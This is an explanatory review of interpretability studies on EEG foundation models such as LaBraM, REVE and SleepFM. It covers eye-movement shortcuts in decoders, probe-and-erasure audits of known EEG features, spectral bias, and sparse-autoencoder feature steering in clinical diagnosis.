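Other experiments show how much eye movements can help a decoder. *Recognition of Brain Waves of Left and Right Hand Movement Imagery* (2015) describes an experiment in which participants were told to turn their eyes towards the hand they were imagining, because this made left and right easier to tell apart. The paper notes that F7 and F8, electrodes next to the temples, pick up eye movements well. *Handwriting decoding as a challenging motor task for EEG Foundation Models* (Ravishankar, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) re-examines an experiment in which people wrote each of ten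 characters in its own box on a tablet. The original decoder was 94 per cent accurate. A single signal component for horizontal eye movement was enough to reach 85.6 per cent.

However, this mechanism does not fit the failed runs well. The people in the test set saw the same targets, so a decoder that had learned to follow gaze should have worked on them too. The failed runs performed at chance, so they had learned nothing that carried over to new people. Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues suggest that these runs overfitted to eye signals, which would mean that they memorised peculiarities of the training participants' blinks and glances. The heatmaps helped to reveal this fault, but it is different from a shortcut that gives correct answers. If LaBraM learned a working shortcut, it did so in the successful runs.

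### Testing the successful runs

The relevance in the successful runs was on one side of the head, as one might expect for a left/right task. But Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues noticed that the outermost electrodes were closer to the motor areas for the face and eyes than to those for the hands. They chose ten electrodes around the temples and above the ears, five on each side, and trained 20 new decoders on each of three sets of electrodes. Average balanced accuracy was 66.4 per cent with all 64 electrodes, 63.5 per cent with only those ten, and 58.4 per cent with the other 54.

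The medians differ more, at 73.6 per cent with all the electrodes and 53.0 per cent without the ten (p = 0.028), because runs tended either to succeed or to fail. The remaining 54 included electrodes over the hand areas, but most decoders trained on them did little better than chance, which is stronger evidence of reliance on eye movements than the heatmaps are.

The experiment still does not show where the signal came from. The ten electrodes could pick up brain activity that controls the eyes, voltage from the eyes, or tension in the face muscles. Two of them, C5 and C6, are also next to the usual sites for hand movement. The researchers did not remove ten electrodes from another part of the head for comparison, so some of the loss could come from having fewer electrodes.

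Širca and colleagues provide an independent check on the same collection, using a four-way task that also included movements of both fists or both feet. On imagined movement, LaBraM lost 2.4 percentage points when they zeroed the electrodes over the motor areas, and 8.3 points when they zeroed a group at the front and back of the head. The motor group included six of the ten suspect electrodes but not the four closest to the eyes, which fits the eye-movement explanation. However, the electrodes at the back record the brain's response to seeing the target, whose position also indicates the correct answer. A decoder could therefore have used that response even if the participant's eyes never moved.

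### A possible sign of arousal

Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues also used the heatmaps to look for something new. In the virtual-reality study, participants continuously reported their feelings with a thumb on a touchpad. The researchers trained LaBraM to predict whether a person's arousal, or level of excitement, was above or below that person's median.

The maps repeatedly showed high relevance at P6, an electrode towards the back right of the head, which earlier studies had linked to arousal. High relevance also appeared at four electrodes near the top of the head, over areas involved in touch and movement. The researchers propose that arousal may put the brain into a particular state of readiness to move.

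Thumb movement is the obvious rival explanation, since the brain activity that precedes a voluntary movement is strong in this area. Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues reply that participants also used the thumb to report positive and negative feelings, and the central pattern did not appear when LaBraM predicted those. Thumb movement alone is therefore unlikely to have produced the pattern. But people may move their thumbs more often or more abruptly when they are excited, whether the feeling is pleasant or not. Researchers could test this by comparing periods of high and low arousal in which the thumb stayed still.

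LaBraM predicted arousal weakly. Its best version had a balanced accuracy of 55.6 per cent, which means it would label about 56 of 100 windows correctly if half of them were high in arousal. The averaged map includes the roughly 44 wrong decisions too. Repeating the experiment with different groups of test participants gave similar accuracies, so the model probably did detect something, but its map describes a slight tendency. The version trained from scratch did at least as well as the pretrained ones and produced the same central pattern, so the hypothesis does not depend on anything LaBraM learned in pretraining.

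### From heatmap to cause

Retraining a decoder often produced the same map with the colours reversed, so an electrode that raised the score in one run appeared to lower it in the next. This happened even in the heartbeat task. Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues therefore interpret only the size of the relevance. Their maps can show that the central electrodes were important for arousal, but not whether activity there counted towards "high" or "low".

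The sign carries information about single decisions, since the deletion test relied on it, but averaging may make it unreliable. The relevances for each recording add up to roughly the model's score, so two runs that lean slightly towards opposite labels could have average maps with opposite signs.

Signals also mix as they spread across the scalp, so high relevance above the eyes does not prove that a decoder uses eye movements to tell left from right. The decoder may only be subtracting eye-movement signals from the other electrodes' recordings, as in the two-channel example of Haufe and colleagues.

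The model then mixes the electrodes' signals further. Avramidis, Tashev and Emmanouilidou (2026), in *Probing Spatial and Spectral Grounding in EEG Foundation Models*, added noise to one electrode at a time in five models, including LaBraM. By the late layers, between 72 and 87 per cent of the resulting change was in the representations of other electrodes. They also scrambled the codes LaBraM uses for electrode positions. This greatly changed its internal vectors, but its accuracy on imagined movement fell by only 1.2 points, from a modest 35.4 per cent on a four-way task. A property can therefore have a large effect inside a model without much affecting its decisions.

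The researchers also found their patterns by looking at the maps, which they acknowledge is open to bias. They later ran statistical tests, but on the same maps. For arousal, the tests picked out 15 electrodes, including five the researchers had singled out by eye. The tests treated each training run as a separate observation, although all the arousal runs used the same eight test participants. The low p-values therefore show that retraining LaBraM tends to reproduce the pattern, but they give little evidence about whether it would appear in other people.

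Prior knowledge influenced the interpretation too. The maps for positive and negative feelings were also consistent, but most of the electrodes in them were near face and neck muscles and did not match earlier findings, so the researchers called the result inconclusive. That caution was sensible, but it means they treated a consistent map as a hypothesis about the brain only when it looked plausible.

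### Deploying such a decoder

If a company used one of the successful fist decoders to steer a wheelchair, a user who imagined closing the left fist while glancing at a door on the right might turn right. Some people with severe paralysis cannot move their eyes, and the decoder might not work for them. For users who can, an eye tracker would do the same job more simply, and everyone would know what it was measuring.

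The company could not have told from the test score that the decoder relied on eye movements. Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues note that accuracies above 70 per cent are about normal for fine-tuned foundation models on such tasks, and the test participants had the same targets on their screens as the training participants. Whoever approves the decoder therefore needs a test in which people look one way while imagining a movement on the other side, such as looking left while imagining moving the right fist. They should also ask for the result of every training run, since the same procedure produced decoders with accuracies from about 50 to 75 per cent.

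Cleaning the existing recordings is unlikely to be enough. Ravishankar and colleagues argue that classifiers will almost always find what remains of a confound after preprocessing. *EEG-based Decoding of Selective Visual Attention in Superimposed Videos* (2024) similarly argues that attempts to remove eye artifacts only suppress them, and that the brain activity controlling the eyes is hard to separate from other brain activity. If the successful LaBraM runs relied on that activity, filtering out eye voltage would not remove the shortcut.

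A better experiment avoids the problem by controlling where participants look. In *The Smartphone Brain Scanner* (2013), the instructions for imagined left and right finger movements appeared in the centre of the screen, where the participant had to keep looking. Ravishankar and colleagues showed each letter briefly, then a blank screen, and then a cross for participants to look at while they wrote. EEGNet identified which of four letters it was 41.3 per cent of the time, where chance is 25 per cent, and a fine-tuned REVE did so 32.2 per cent of the time. When the decoder was not given the exact start time of the movement, as it would not be in everyday use, average accuracy fell to 32.4 per cent. These figures are much lower than 94 per cent, but they are a more realistic basis for deciding whether a paralysed person could depend on the system.

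## An audit of 63 known EEG features in three foundation models

A heatmap can show that a decoder depends on an electrode, but not what the decoder detects there. Neurologists already have names for many of the patterns it might detect, such as a slow rhythm or two regions that oscillate in step. *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) lists 63 of these known features and tests whether three foundation models represent each one internally and whether their decisions depend on it. It then measures how much of the models' performance a simple classifier can match with known features alone.

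The three models are LaBraM, CBraMod and the model from *CSBrain* (2025). Like CBraMod, the CSBrain model is a transformer pretrained to rebuild hidden waveforms. Its training data was more than 9,000 hours of hospital recordings. The audit team left all three networks unchanged and trained only a linear classifier on top for each task. Fine-tuning a whole network could change the features it relies on.

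### The features and the tasks

| Family | Features | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shape of the waveform | 10 | How often the voltage crosses zero |
| Frequency | 16 | Power in the theta band (4–8 hertz) |
| Changes in rhythms over time | 11 | How much the strength of theta fluctuates within a sample |
| Complexity | 7 | How unpredictable the order of rises and falls is |
| Coupling between frequencies | 5 | Whether fast activity strengthens at one phase of a slow rhythm |
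| Relations between electrodes | 14 | How closely the signals at two electrodes vary together |

The models had to recognise depression, seizures, sleep stages, slowing in hospital recordings, and stress, which here means doing mental arithmetic rather than resting. Three models, five tasks and 63 features make 945 combinations.

The team calculated most features separately at each electrode, then kept only six summary numbers across the electrodes, such as the mean and maximum. A slow rhythm over the left temple therefore gets the same values as an identical rhythm over the right temple.

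### Reading a feature out of a network

A probe tries to predict a feature z from the network's internal activity h, which here is a list of 200 numbers averaged over all the tokens in one layer. The team used ridge regression, which chooses the weights W that minimise

Σ (z − Wh)² + λ‖W‖²

The first term is the prediction error. The second penalises large weights, so that the probe is less likely to fit noise, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The team then scored the probe on people whose recordings it had not been trained on:

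R² = 1 − Σ (z − ẑ)² / Σ (z − z̄)²

Here ẑ is the prediction and z̄ is the feature's average value. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the probe does no better than guessing the average. The team fitted a probe at each of the 12 layers and kept the best one.

A feature counted as encoded if a probe predicted it with an R² of at least 0.04 and beat two control probes by at least 0.01. One control learned from shuffled feature values and the other from random numbers. By this standard, the models encoded 847 of the 945 combinations, or 89.6 per cent. A feature could pass even if the probe predicted only 4 per cent of its variance, but frequency features had much higher median scores, between 0.7 and 0.85.

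The controls make it unlikely that the probes were fitting noise, but they do not show that the models learned these features in pretraining. Band power is a simple property of the input, and a network with random weights might preserve much of it. Maye-Lasserre and colleagues compared pretrained networks with random copies for this reason, but the audit did not. Probes also cannot show that a model uses a feature. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews further limitations of the method.

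### Removing a feature

Suppose a layer's activity consists of two numbers, (2, 1), and a feature lies along the direction (0.6, 0.8). The amount of activity in that direction is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Subtracting 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6) from the activity leaves (0.8, −0.6). The amount in the feature's direction is now 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0, and the rest of the network receives (0.8, −0.6) instead of (2, 1).

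In the real networks, the team found the directions from the covariance between the activity and the feature in the training recordings. A feature with six summary numbers can have up to six directions, which form the columns of a matrix U. With μ as the average activity, the edit is:

erased h = h − UUᵀ(h − μ)

The team ran the rest of the network on the edited activity and measured how far the test score fell. A feature counted as used if it was encoded and the fall was both statistically reliable, after correcting for testing 63 features, and larger than the fall from removing random directions. In 648 combinations, or 68.6 per cent, the feature counted as used. In another 199, it was encoded but failed at least one of the other two criteria. Fifty of the 63 features counted as used in all three models on at least two tasks.

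### Are the controls strict enough?

Random directions are a weak control because removing one usually takes out much less of the activity than the eraser does. The eraser picks directions that have high covariance with the feature, and covariance grows with how much the activity varies, so it tends to remove a large part of the activity. Removing more of the activity is likely to do more damage, whatever the feature.

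The team also built erasers from shuffled feature values and from random numbers. These are stricter controls because they also tend to remove the directions in which the activity varies most. The team used a further probe to check whether the feature was gone. It recorded the results of these checks but did not require a feature to pass them.

Some of the falls in score look like the result of general damage to the network. For LaBraM on seizure detection, all 63 features counted as used, and the median fall was between 0.021 and 0.030 in every family of features. On the slowing task, erasing any one of several very different features lowered LaBraM's score by about 0.529, from 0.700 to 0.171. A classifier that gave every sample the same label would score about 0.167 if the three classes were equally common. The erasures had apparently stopped the network from telling the classes apart,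 so these results are little help in working out what each feature contributes.

The statistical tests also treated samples as independent, but samples from one person resemble each other. The stress test set has 192 five-second samples, about four people's worth, so the results are less certain than the tests imply.

### Erasing one feature damages its neighbours

Suppose one internal number tracks feature A and another tracks feature B. Each has a variance of 1, their correlation is 0.75, and the classifier uses only B. The covariance of the two numbers with A is (1, 0.75), which has the direction (0.8, 0.6). Erasing that direction changes the second number from B to 0.64B − 0.48A, which has a correlation of 0.66 with B. This makes the classifier worse, so A could count as used even though the classifier never used it.

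The list contains many such neighbours, including the variance of the waveform and its square root, the standard deviation. To avoid double counting, the team grouped features in the same family that had correlations of at least 0.8 and counted only the one with the largest effect from each group. The family averages barely changed. But the grouping did not alter which features counted as used, and it ignored correlations between families, such as the close relationship between a waveform's variance and its total power across frequencies.

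The eraser is also a simplified version of *LEACE* (2023), a method that removes everything a linear probe could use while changing the activity as little as possible. LEACE takes account of how the internal numbers vary together, given by their covariance matrix Σ:

erased h = h − Σ^½ ŨŨᵀ Σ^−½ (h − μ)

The columns of Ũ are directions found after rescaling the activity so that its values are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The audit skips this rescaling, so it can remove more than it needs to. In the example with A and B, the simplified eraser changes the activity by an average squared distance of 1.72, compared with 1.56 for LEACE.

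Switching to LEACE would not solve the problem of correlated features, because it would leave B − 0.75A, which also has a correlation of 0.66 with B. SPLINCE, another eraser discussed in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026), preserves the covariance between the activity and the task label. That is useful for removing an unwanted property without harming performance, but a test of whether the model uses a feature has to break that connection. The audit therefore supports the claim that the model uses something that varies with theta power, but not the stronger claim that it uses theta power itself.

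### How much known features recover

For the last step, the team trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier with one visible weight per input, on the features that had counted as used. They compared it with the foundation model and with the same kind of classifier trained on random numbers:

closure = (known features − random numbers) / (foundation model − random numbers)

If random numbers score 0.50, the model scores 0.90 and known features score 0.82, the closure ratio is (0.82 − 0.50) / (0.90 − 0.50) = 0.80. Known features recover 80 per cent of the model's advantage over random numbers.

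The average over the 15 model-task pairs was 79.3 per cent. The table gives the average for each task across the three models. Its last column shows the result of the same formula when applied to the team's reported scores for a much simpler classifier, which received only the power in five frequency bands.

| Task | People in the dataset | Features used, out of 3 × 63 | Closure with used features | Closure with five band powers |
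|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 64 | 137 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Sleep stages | 100 | 158 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Seizure detection | 14 | 137 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Slowing | 28 | 134 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Stress | 36 | 82 | 0.56 | 0.57 |

The five band powers recover 82 per cent on average, slightly more than the features that the erasure tests selected. The selected features help with sleep staging but do worse on seizures and slowing. The slowing task has only 109 training samples, and the full list expands to 328 columns of numbers, so the larger classifiers probably overfit.

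This weakens the team's suggestion that the remaining gap on the harder tasks may come from the models using signals that researchers have not yet named, or combinations that a linear classifier cannot capture. On slowing, the five band powers scored 0.693 and LaBraM scored 0.700, so LaBraM has almost no gap to explain. CSBrain scored 0.932, which makes it a better place to look for such signals or combinations. Sparse autoencoders could help, because they search a network for features without needing a predefined list.

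The gap on stress may arise because the audit discarded electrode positions. In *The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models*, Lin, Wu and Jung (2026) used recordings from the same mental-arithmetic collection and trained a logistic regression on 101 known features, with separate values for each electrode. Its balanced accuracy was 84.7 per cent, while LaBraM, CBraMod and REVE scored between 69 and 76 per cent. The study classified whole recordings rather than the audit's five-second samples, so the scores are not directly comparable, but known features clearly carry more information about stress than the audit suggests.

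The team also reports that replacing the selected features with the same number of randomly chosen ones lowered closure by 0.05 to 0.15 in every case. This cannot be true of LaBraM on seizure detection, where all 63 features were selected.

### The same score for different reasons

The simple classifier and the network can disagree about individual patients even when the closure ratio is near 1. Two classifiers that each label 90 of 100 recordings correctly can disagree on 20 of them if they mislabel different recordings. Even when they give the same label, they may arrive at it in different ways. A clinic therefore could not use the simple classifier's weights to justify the network's label.

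A logistic regression could replace the network. In the depression task, a regression on five band powers reached an AUROC of 0.981, compared with 0.984 for LaBraM. The regression's weights show exactly how it reaches its output, so a patient who challenged the result could get a faithful account of the calculation.

Known features can still be shortcuts. Lin and colleagues point out that good accuracy on unseen people may reflect stable personal traits that happen to correlate with the diagnosis in a particular group. With 64 people, a difference in age or medication between the patients and the healthy volunteers could give both classifiers high scores.

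### Changing the recording instead

In *EEG-FM-Audit*, Wang, Yang and Coyle (2026) avoided the difficulties of editing a model's internal activity by changing the EEG recording instead. They tested LaBraM and three other fine-tuned foundation models by adding noise to the signals from a region of the scalp, removing a frequency band, or scrambling the signal's timing.

Their most detailed tests used hospital recordings with six types of event. Mild noise at the frontal electrodes lowered LaBraM's balanced accuracy by 27.5 percentage points, while the same noise at an equal number of random electrodes lowered it by 9.6. With stronger noise the difference nearly disappeared (25.3 against 22.7), presumably because the recordings had become too corrupted to classify. The team also removed one four-hertz band at a time. Removing everything below 4 hertz lowered LaBraM's accuracy by 13.7 points,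 and removing the next band lowered it by 2.6. Removing higher bands made no significant difference.

Wang and colleagues connect these results with slow waves and frontal activity in epilepsy. But eye movements, one of the six event types, also produce slow signals that are strongest at the front of the head. Separate scores for each event type would show whether the damage mainly affected recognition of eye movements or of epileptic activity.

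Scrambling the timing kept the power at every frequency but replaced the phases, which determine where the peaks and troughs fall. Every model got worse on every dataset, which suggests that they use more than band power. However, Wang and colleagues gave all the channels the same random phases, so the signals at all electrodes rose and fell together at each frequency. Real recordings don't do this, so part of the drop in performance may come from the unfamiliar input.

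The study also shows how much a comparison depends on the effort put into tuning the smaller model. On imagined hand movements, tuning raised EEGNet's balanced accuracy from 49.8 to 68.0 per cent, while LaBraM reached 54.4 per cent after its own tuning. The best foundation models still scored highest on the two large hospital datasets.

### A bias towards slow background activity

Much of the power in EEG belongs to no particular rhythm. This aperiodic background falls steadily as frequency rises, roughly as

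power at frequency f = A / f^β

If β is 2, the background has 100 times as much power at 2 hertz as at 20. A network trained to rebuild the waveform with the least squared error therefore reduces its error far more by reproducing the slow activity accurately than the fast activity. Kommineni, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Aperiodic and Low-Frequency Spectral Bias in Reconstruction based EEG Foundation Models* that this leads networks to neglect faster rhythms, which many movement decoders need.

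They tested the same three models as the 63-feature audit on artificial signals in which they could vary one property at a time. Linear regressions on the models' internal activity predicted A and β well, but not the frequency of an added rhythm. The regressions could predict the strength of a rhythm at 10 hertz, but did worse as its frequency rose towards 50 hertz.

These findings suggest another reading of the audit. Taking logarithms of the background formula gives:

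log power = log A − β log f

A linear probe could predict the background's log power in every band, and the log ratios between bands, from a network that encoded only log A and β and detected no rhythms. Several of the audit's frequency features could therefore be versions of the same two numbers. None of the 63 features directly measures β. To find out whether a model detects an alpha rhythm, researchers would need to subtract the background before calculating alpha power.

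The cause of the bias is less certain. *Spectral Considerations on Unsupervised Time-domain EEG Representation Learning with Deep Networks* (2026) also finds that training with squared error favours strong, slow components. But LaBraM predicts codebook entries instead of waveforms, and Avramidis and colleagues note that the models also differ in the frequency information they receive. Kommineni and colleagues also did not train otherwise identical networks with a different objective. In Wang and colleagues' tests, two small networks trained without reconstruction lost 16.9 and 24.9 points when the slowest band was missing, more than LaBraM did. Slow activity may be useful for that task, or easy for any network to learn.

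### Background activity as a sign of who someone is

The background also differs between people and stays fairly stable within each person. Kommineni and colleagues trained linear classifiers on LaBraM's internal activity and scored them with Cohen's κ. On one dataset of imagined movements, the classifiers scored 0.94 for identifying the person but only 0.21 for the movement. On sleep data, they scored 0.26 for the person and 0.69 for the sleep stage. Sleep stages involve strong slow waves, and the sleep recordings had only two channels, which gave the model less information about the person.

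A decoder may also rely on the background for diagnosis. *A spectral audit framework reveals task-dependent aperiodic reliance across EEG and ECG* (2026) reports that flattening the background in normal and abnormal hospital recordings lowered LaBraM's score by 0.075 and BIOT's by 0.110. The lost information could be a sign of disease or a personal trait that happened to coincide with the diagnosis.

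Lin and colleagues used the full LEACE method to erase the information that linear probes could use to identify people, then tested whether the models could still perform the task. When each person had recordings from both classes, such as rest and arithmetic, accuracy rose by 6 to 12 points because the identity information had been interfering with the task.

The same test cannot work when each person has only one label, as in a comparison of patients with healthy volunteers. Erasing the information that identifies each person also erases the diagnosis. Lin and colleagues recommend recording the same person in both states where the condition allows it. For depression, that could mean recording patients while they are ill and again after they recover.

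## Finding and naming the internal features of clinical EEG models

The audit in *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* could test only the 63 properties on its list. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that instead learns a large dictionary of features from a model's internal activity, then represents that activity using only a few of them at a time. Researchers still have to work out what each feature represents, which is the harder part.

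*Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) applied the method to a transformer trained on recordings of nerve-cell activity. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of EEG Foundation Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lehn-Schiøler, Kjær and colleagues (2026) applied it to the clinical EEG models REVE, LaBraM and SleepFM. SleepFM's developers pretrained it on 585,000 hours of overnight sleep studies, which record the heart, muscles and breathing as well as the brain.

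The EEG recordings came from 3,036 adults and children and were made with a device from BrainCapture, a company that employs several of the researchers. Of these recordings, 917 were abnormal, and about 700 of those contained epileptiform discharges, the brief sharp waves typical of epilepsy. The team fine-tuned each model to tell normal from abnormal recordings, then froze it and studied its layers.

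### Why single neurons are hard to read

A layer of SleepFM represents each second of a recording with 128 numbers, one for each artificial neuron. Individual neurons are hard to interpret because a network can represent more features, such as slow waves or muscle activity, than it has neurons, as long as only a few features occur at once. Researchers call this superposition. Each feature has its own direction, meaning a particular combination of neurons, and each neuron takes part in many features. *Glyph* (2026), which studies models of medical images, reports and laboratory tests, likewise finds that a single dimension usually mixes unrelated clinical concepts.

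Suppose a layer has only two neurons. Slow waves activate the first, in the direction (1, 0), and muscle activity activates the second, in the direction (0, 1). An epileptic spike activates both, in the direction (0.6, 0.8). If their activations are 0.6 and 0.8, the cause could be a spike, or slow waves and muscle activity together. But if features are rare, the spike is the better guess, because it explains both activations with one feature instead of two.

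Sparse coding turns this guess into a method by looking for the description that uses the fewest features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) traces the idea to neuroscience, where researchers proposed that the brain represents information with a few active signals. In the 1990s, others broke down natural images this way and found that the resulting components resembled the responses of cells in the visual cortex.

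### Rewriting activity as a few features

Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues used a TopK sparse autoencoder, which has two steps:

z = TopK(W_enc (a − μ) / σ, k)

â = W_dec z + b_dec

Here, a is the layer's activity for one token, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each number in a over the training recordings. The matrix W_enc is used to compute a score for every feature in the dictionary. TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero, which gives the sparse code z. The second step rebuilds the activity from z. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and b_dec is a constant. Training minimises the squared difference between the rebuilt activity â and the original.

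In the two-neuron example, if each feature's scoring weights equal its direction and there is no rescaling, slow waves score 0.6, muscle activity scores 0.8, and the spike scores 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1. With k = 1, the program keeps only the spike and rebuilds 1 × (0.6, 0.8), which matches the original exactly. It would also have picked the spike if slow waves and muscle activity had really occurred together, and that would have been wrong, so perfect reconstruction does not prove that the features are the right ones.

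The researchers tried dictionaries between 1 and 64 times as large as the layer and increased k, the number of features active at once, in proportion. They preferred sizes that gave many features matching a single clinical concept and few useless ones. They most often chose eight times the size of the layer, which gives 1,024 features for SleepFM, 1,600 for LaBraM and 4,096 for REVE, with k set to 64.

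With a fixed k, a quiet second of EEG and a second of seizure activity both get 64 features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) lists this as a drawback, since some examples contain more structure than others. A variant called BatchTopK instead keeps the highest scores across a whole batch of examples. The documentation of a dictionary for an fMRI model, *BatchTopK sparse autoencoder over BrainLM token activations*, warns that this makes the cut-off depend on the batch, so the same recording can get different features in different batches. The developers therefore store one fixed threshold. A hospital that showed such features to patients would need to do the same, or one patient's explanation could depend on which other recordings were in the batch.

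### Putting the rebuilt activity back into the model

Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues checked whether the dictionary kept the information needed for diagnosis. One layer at a time, they replaced each layer's activity with the dictionary's reconstruction and ran the rest of the model.

| Model | Layers | Numbers per token | AUROC, original activity | AUROC, rebuilt activity (average over layers) | Largest fall at any layer |
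|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SleepFM | 3 | 128 | 0.954 | 0.951 | 0.005 |
| REVE | 22 | 512 | 0.944 | 0.944 | 0.006 |
| LaBraM | 12 | 200 | 0.939 | 0.933 | 0.017 |

The AUROC never fell by more than 0.017, and LaBraM had measurable losses only in its first three layers. The dictionaries therefore keep nearly all the information that separates normal from abnormal recordings. But this test is fairly easy to pass. For SleepFM, the program rebuilds only 128 numbers from 64 active features, so even a dictionary with no meaningful entries might do well.

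*ECG-InterpBench* (Duan and Qiu, 2026) tested that possibility on six models of heart recordings. For each of 49 clinical measurements, such as heart rate, Duan and Qiu picked the single feature that tracked it best and checked the correlation on new recordings. The average correlation was only 0.034 to 0.088 higher for features from trained dictionaries than for features from random ones.

Duan and Qiu also trained each dictionary three times from different random starting points and looked for matching features. On one of the two collections of recordings, the average similarity between matched features was only 0.29 to 0.38, where identical dictionaries would score close to 1. The overall space covered by the most active features was more stable, with an overlap of 0.70 to 0.78. Retraining therefore finds roughly the same space but divides it into different features. *Toward Identifiable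 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that it is still poorly understood whether these dictionaries allow a unique solution. If someone names a feature "slow waves" and then retrains the dictionary, the name may no longer apply to any feature.

### Matching features to clinical labels

The team had labels for five concepts: abnormality, age group, sex, psychiatric medication and anti-seizure medication. For each, they trained a linear classifier on the layer's activity, for example to separate abnormal recordings from normal ones. The classifier's weights, rescaled to length 1, form the concept direction v. The closer a feature's direction w is to v, the larger the value of |v · w|.

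If the abnormality direction in the two-neuron example is (0.8, 0.6), the spike has an alignment of 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96, slow waves have 0.8, and muscle activity has 0.6. Muscle activity has a substantial alignment even though it is unrelated to disease, because the directions overlap.

A concept direction is a set of classifier weights, so it also has the weakness that Haufe and colleagues found in maps of decoder weights. A feature can align with the direction because the classifier subtracts it to cancel noise, rather than because it is more active in abnormal recordings. The team partly guards against this by separately testing whether each feature is statistically enriched for a concept.

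They then sorted the features. A separable feature matches one concept, an entangled feature matches several, and a dead feature carries no useful information or never becomes active. *Learning transferable human physiology from two million hours of sleep with SleepFM-2* (Thapa, Sun and colleagues, 2026) repeated this sorting on SleepFM's successor, with broader groups of concepts such as sleep stages, demographics and diseases. Entangled features were common in the smallest dictionaries and became steadily rarer as the dictionaries grew, so much of the entanglement in small dictionaries comes from having too few features rather than from the model. Larger dictionaries have a different problem, since *Glyph* reports that TopK autoencoders tend to split broad concepts into many narrow features.

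At every dictionary size, most of SleepFM-2's features matched none of the labelled groups. They could be brain patterns that nobody has described, properties of the equipment, or by-products of the method. The autoencoder finds features without a list of known concepts, but naming them still requires one. Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues acknowledge the same limit, noting that their procedure can verify concepts that have labels but does not discover new ones.

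### Steering a concept

Steering means editing features and observing what changes. To push an abnormal recording towards normal, the program ranks all features by their alignment with the abnormality direction. It then clamps the highest-ranked ones, which means replacing each one's value with its average in normal recordings. If the spike feature has a value of 1 in the abnormal recording and averages 0.1 in normal ones, the program changes it to 0.1. It then rebuilds the layer's activity from the edited feature values.

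A good edit should change the target concept and leave others alone. The researchers measured this with two probes, one for the target and one for an off-target concept. They trained both on unedited activity and did not retrain them. For abnormality, the off-target concept was age. For every other concept, it was abnormality. The program then clamped a growing fraction f of the features, from none to all, and recorded how well each probe still worked:

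Δ = ∫₀¹ (AUROC_off-target − AUROC_target) df

This is the area between the two curves, and it is large if the target probe fails early while the off-target probe survives. However, the area can be positive for an uninteresting reason, such as the off-target concept being easier to read from the start. The team therefore repeated the sweep with features in random order and subtracted the average result:

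excess selectivity = Δ(ranked) − average Δ(random)

Suppose the abnormality probe averages 0.60 over the whole sweep and the age probe averages 0.80, so the area is 0.20. When the program clamps the features in random order, the probes average 0.70 and 0.75, so the area is 0.05. The excess selectivity is the difference, 0.15. Once every feature is clamped, all the edited recordings have identical activity and no probe can distinguish them, so the score measures which probe fails first.

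The probes are not retrained after an edit, so a failing probe does not prove that the information is gone. The edit may have moved it to where the old probe can't detect it but a newly trained one could. Erasure with LEACE is a stricter standard because it prevents even newly trained linear probes from recovering the information. Excess selectivity also covers only one off-target concept, so an edit that removes abnormality and spares age could still damage something that nobody measured.

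### Steerable, entangled or barely encoded

| Outcome | Can a probe read the concept? | Excess selectivity | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerable | Yes | Clearly positive | Abnormality and age in SleepFM's second and third layers; anti-seizure medication in LaBraM's last layer |
| Entangled | Yes | Near zero | Abnormality in REVE; age in LaBraM's fourth layer; psychiatric medication in SleepFM's first layer |
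| Weakly encoded | Barely (AUROC below 0.7) | Little to measure | Sex in all three models |

When two concepts were entangled, clamping the features for one damaged the other about as much as clamping random features did. Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues call the worst of these edits "wrecking-ball" interventions because they damage everything at once.

A model's accuracy does not predict whether its diagnoses can be steered selectively. REVE diagnosed abnormality slightly better than LaBraM did, yet the researchers could not steer abnormality selectively in any of the REVE layers they examined closely. Fine-tuning may have spread the diagnosis too widely across REVE's activity for a small group of features to hold it. Sorting features in advance does not solve the problem either, because the team notes that clamping a feature that looks separable can still cause a collapse.

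### Why it matters that age and abnormality overlap

The normal EEG changes with age. Slow waves that are healthy in a young child can be a sign of disease in an awake adult, so anyone reading a recording has to consider the person's age. A model that uses the same features for age and abnormality may label a healthy person's recording abnormal because it looks typical of an age group in which disease is common. A developer could not fix this just by removing the age features, because the model would then miss real abnormalities.

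Some of the overlap may come from the labels rather than the model. Suppose a collection contains 500 older and 500 younger people, and 40 per cent of the older group and 20 per cent of the younger group have abnormal recordings. Older people then account for 200 of the 300 abnormal recordings (67 per cent) and 300 of the 700 normal ones (43 per cent). A feature that responded only to older age would therefore be more active in abnormal recordings, and an enrichment test could classify it as entangled even though it had nothing to do with disease.

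*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together, no method that only reconstructs a model's activity can reliably separate them without further assumptions. Better data can help separate age from abnormality, for example by including more older people with normal recordings and more younger people with abnormal ones. A clinic can also check for practical harm without looking inside the model, by comparing how often the model raises false alarms in healthy people of different ages.

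Medication raises a similar problem. People who take anti-seizure drugs are likely to have epilepsy, and some of these drugs alter the EEG. A model could therefore detect signs of the treatment instead of the disease, much as a movement decoder can use glances at a target. It would then do worst on undiagnosed people, who need it most. In LaBraM's last layer, clamping the features for anti-seizure medication had relatively little effect on the abnormality probe's performance, which suggests that medication and abnormality are represented at least partly separately there. To find out whether the model relies on signs of medication, researchers would have to measure how clamping these features changes its own diagnoses, ideally for untreated patients.

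Diseases can also overlap. SleepFM-2 predicts 939 conditions from a night's sleep. Thapa and colleagues found that, after adjusting for age, sex and body mass index, a single component accounted for 56.4 per cent of the variation in predicted risks in one health system and 55.5 per cent in another. People who scored high on this component had higher predicted risks for almost every condition. Disease-specific information improved predictions for about three-quarters of the conditions, but only slightly. If SleepFM-2 predicts a high risk of kidney disease, much of that score may reflect poor general health, and an explanation that pointed to kidney-related features would mislead.

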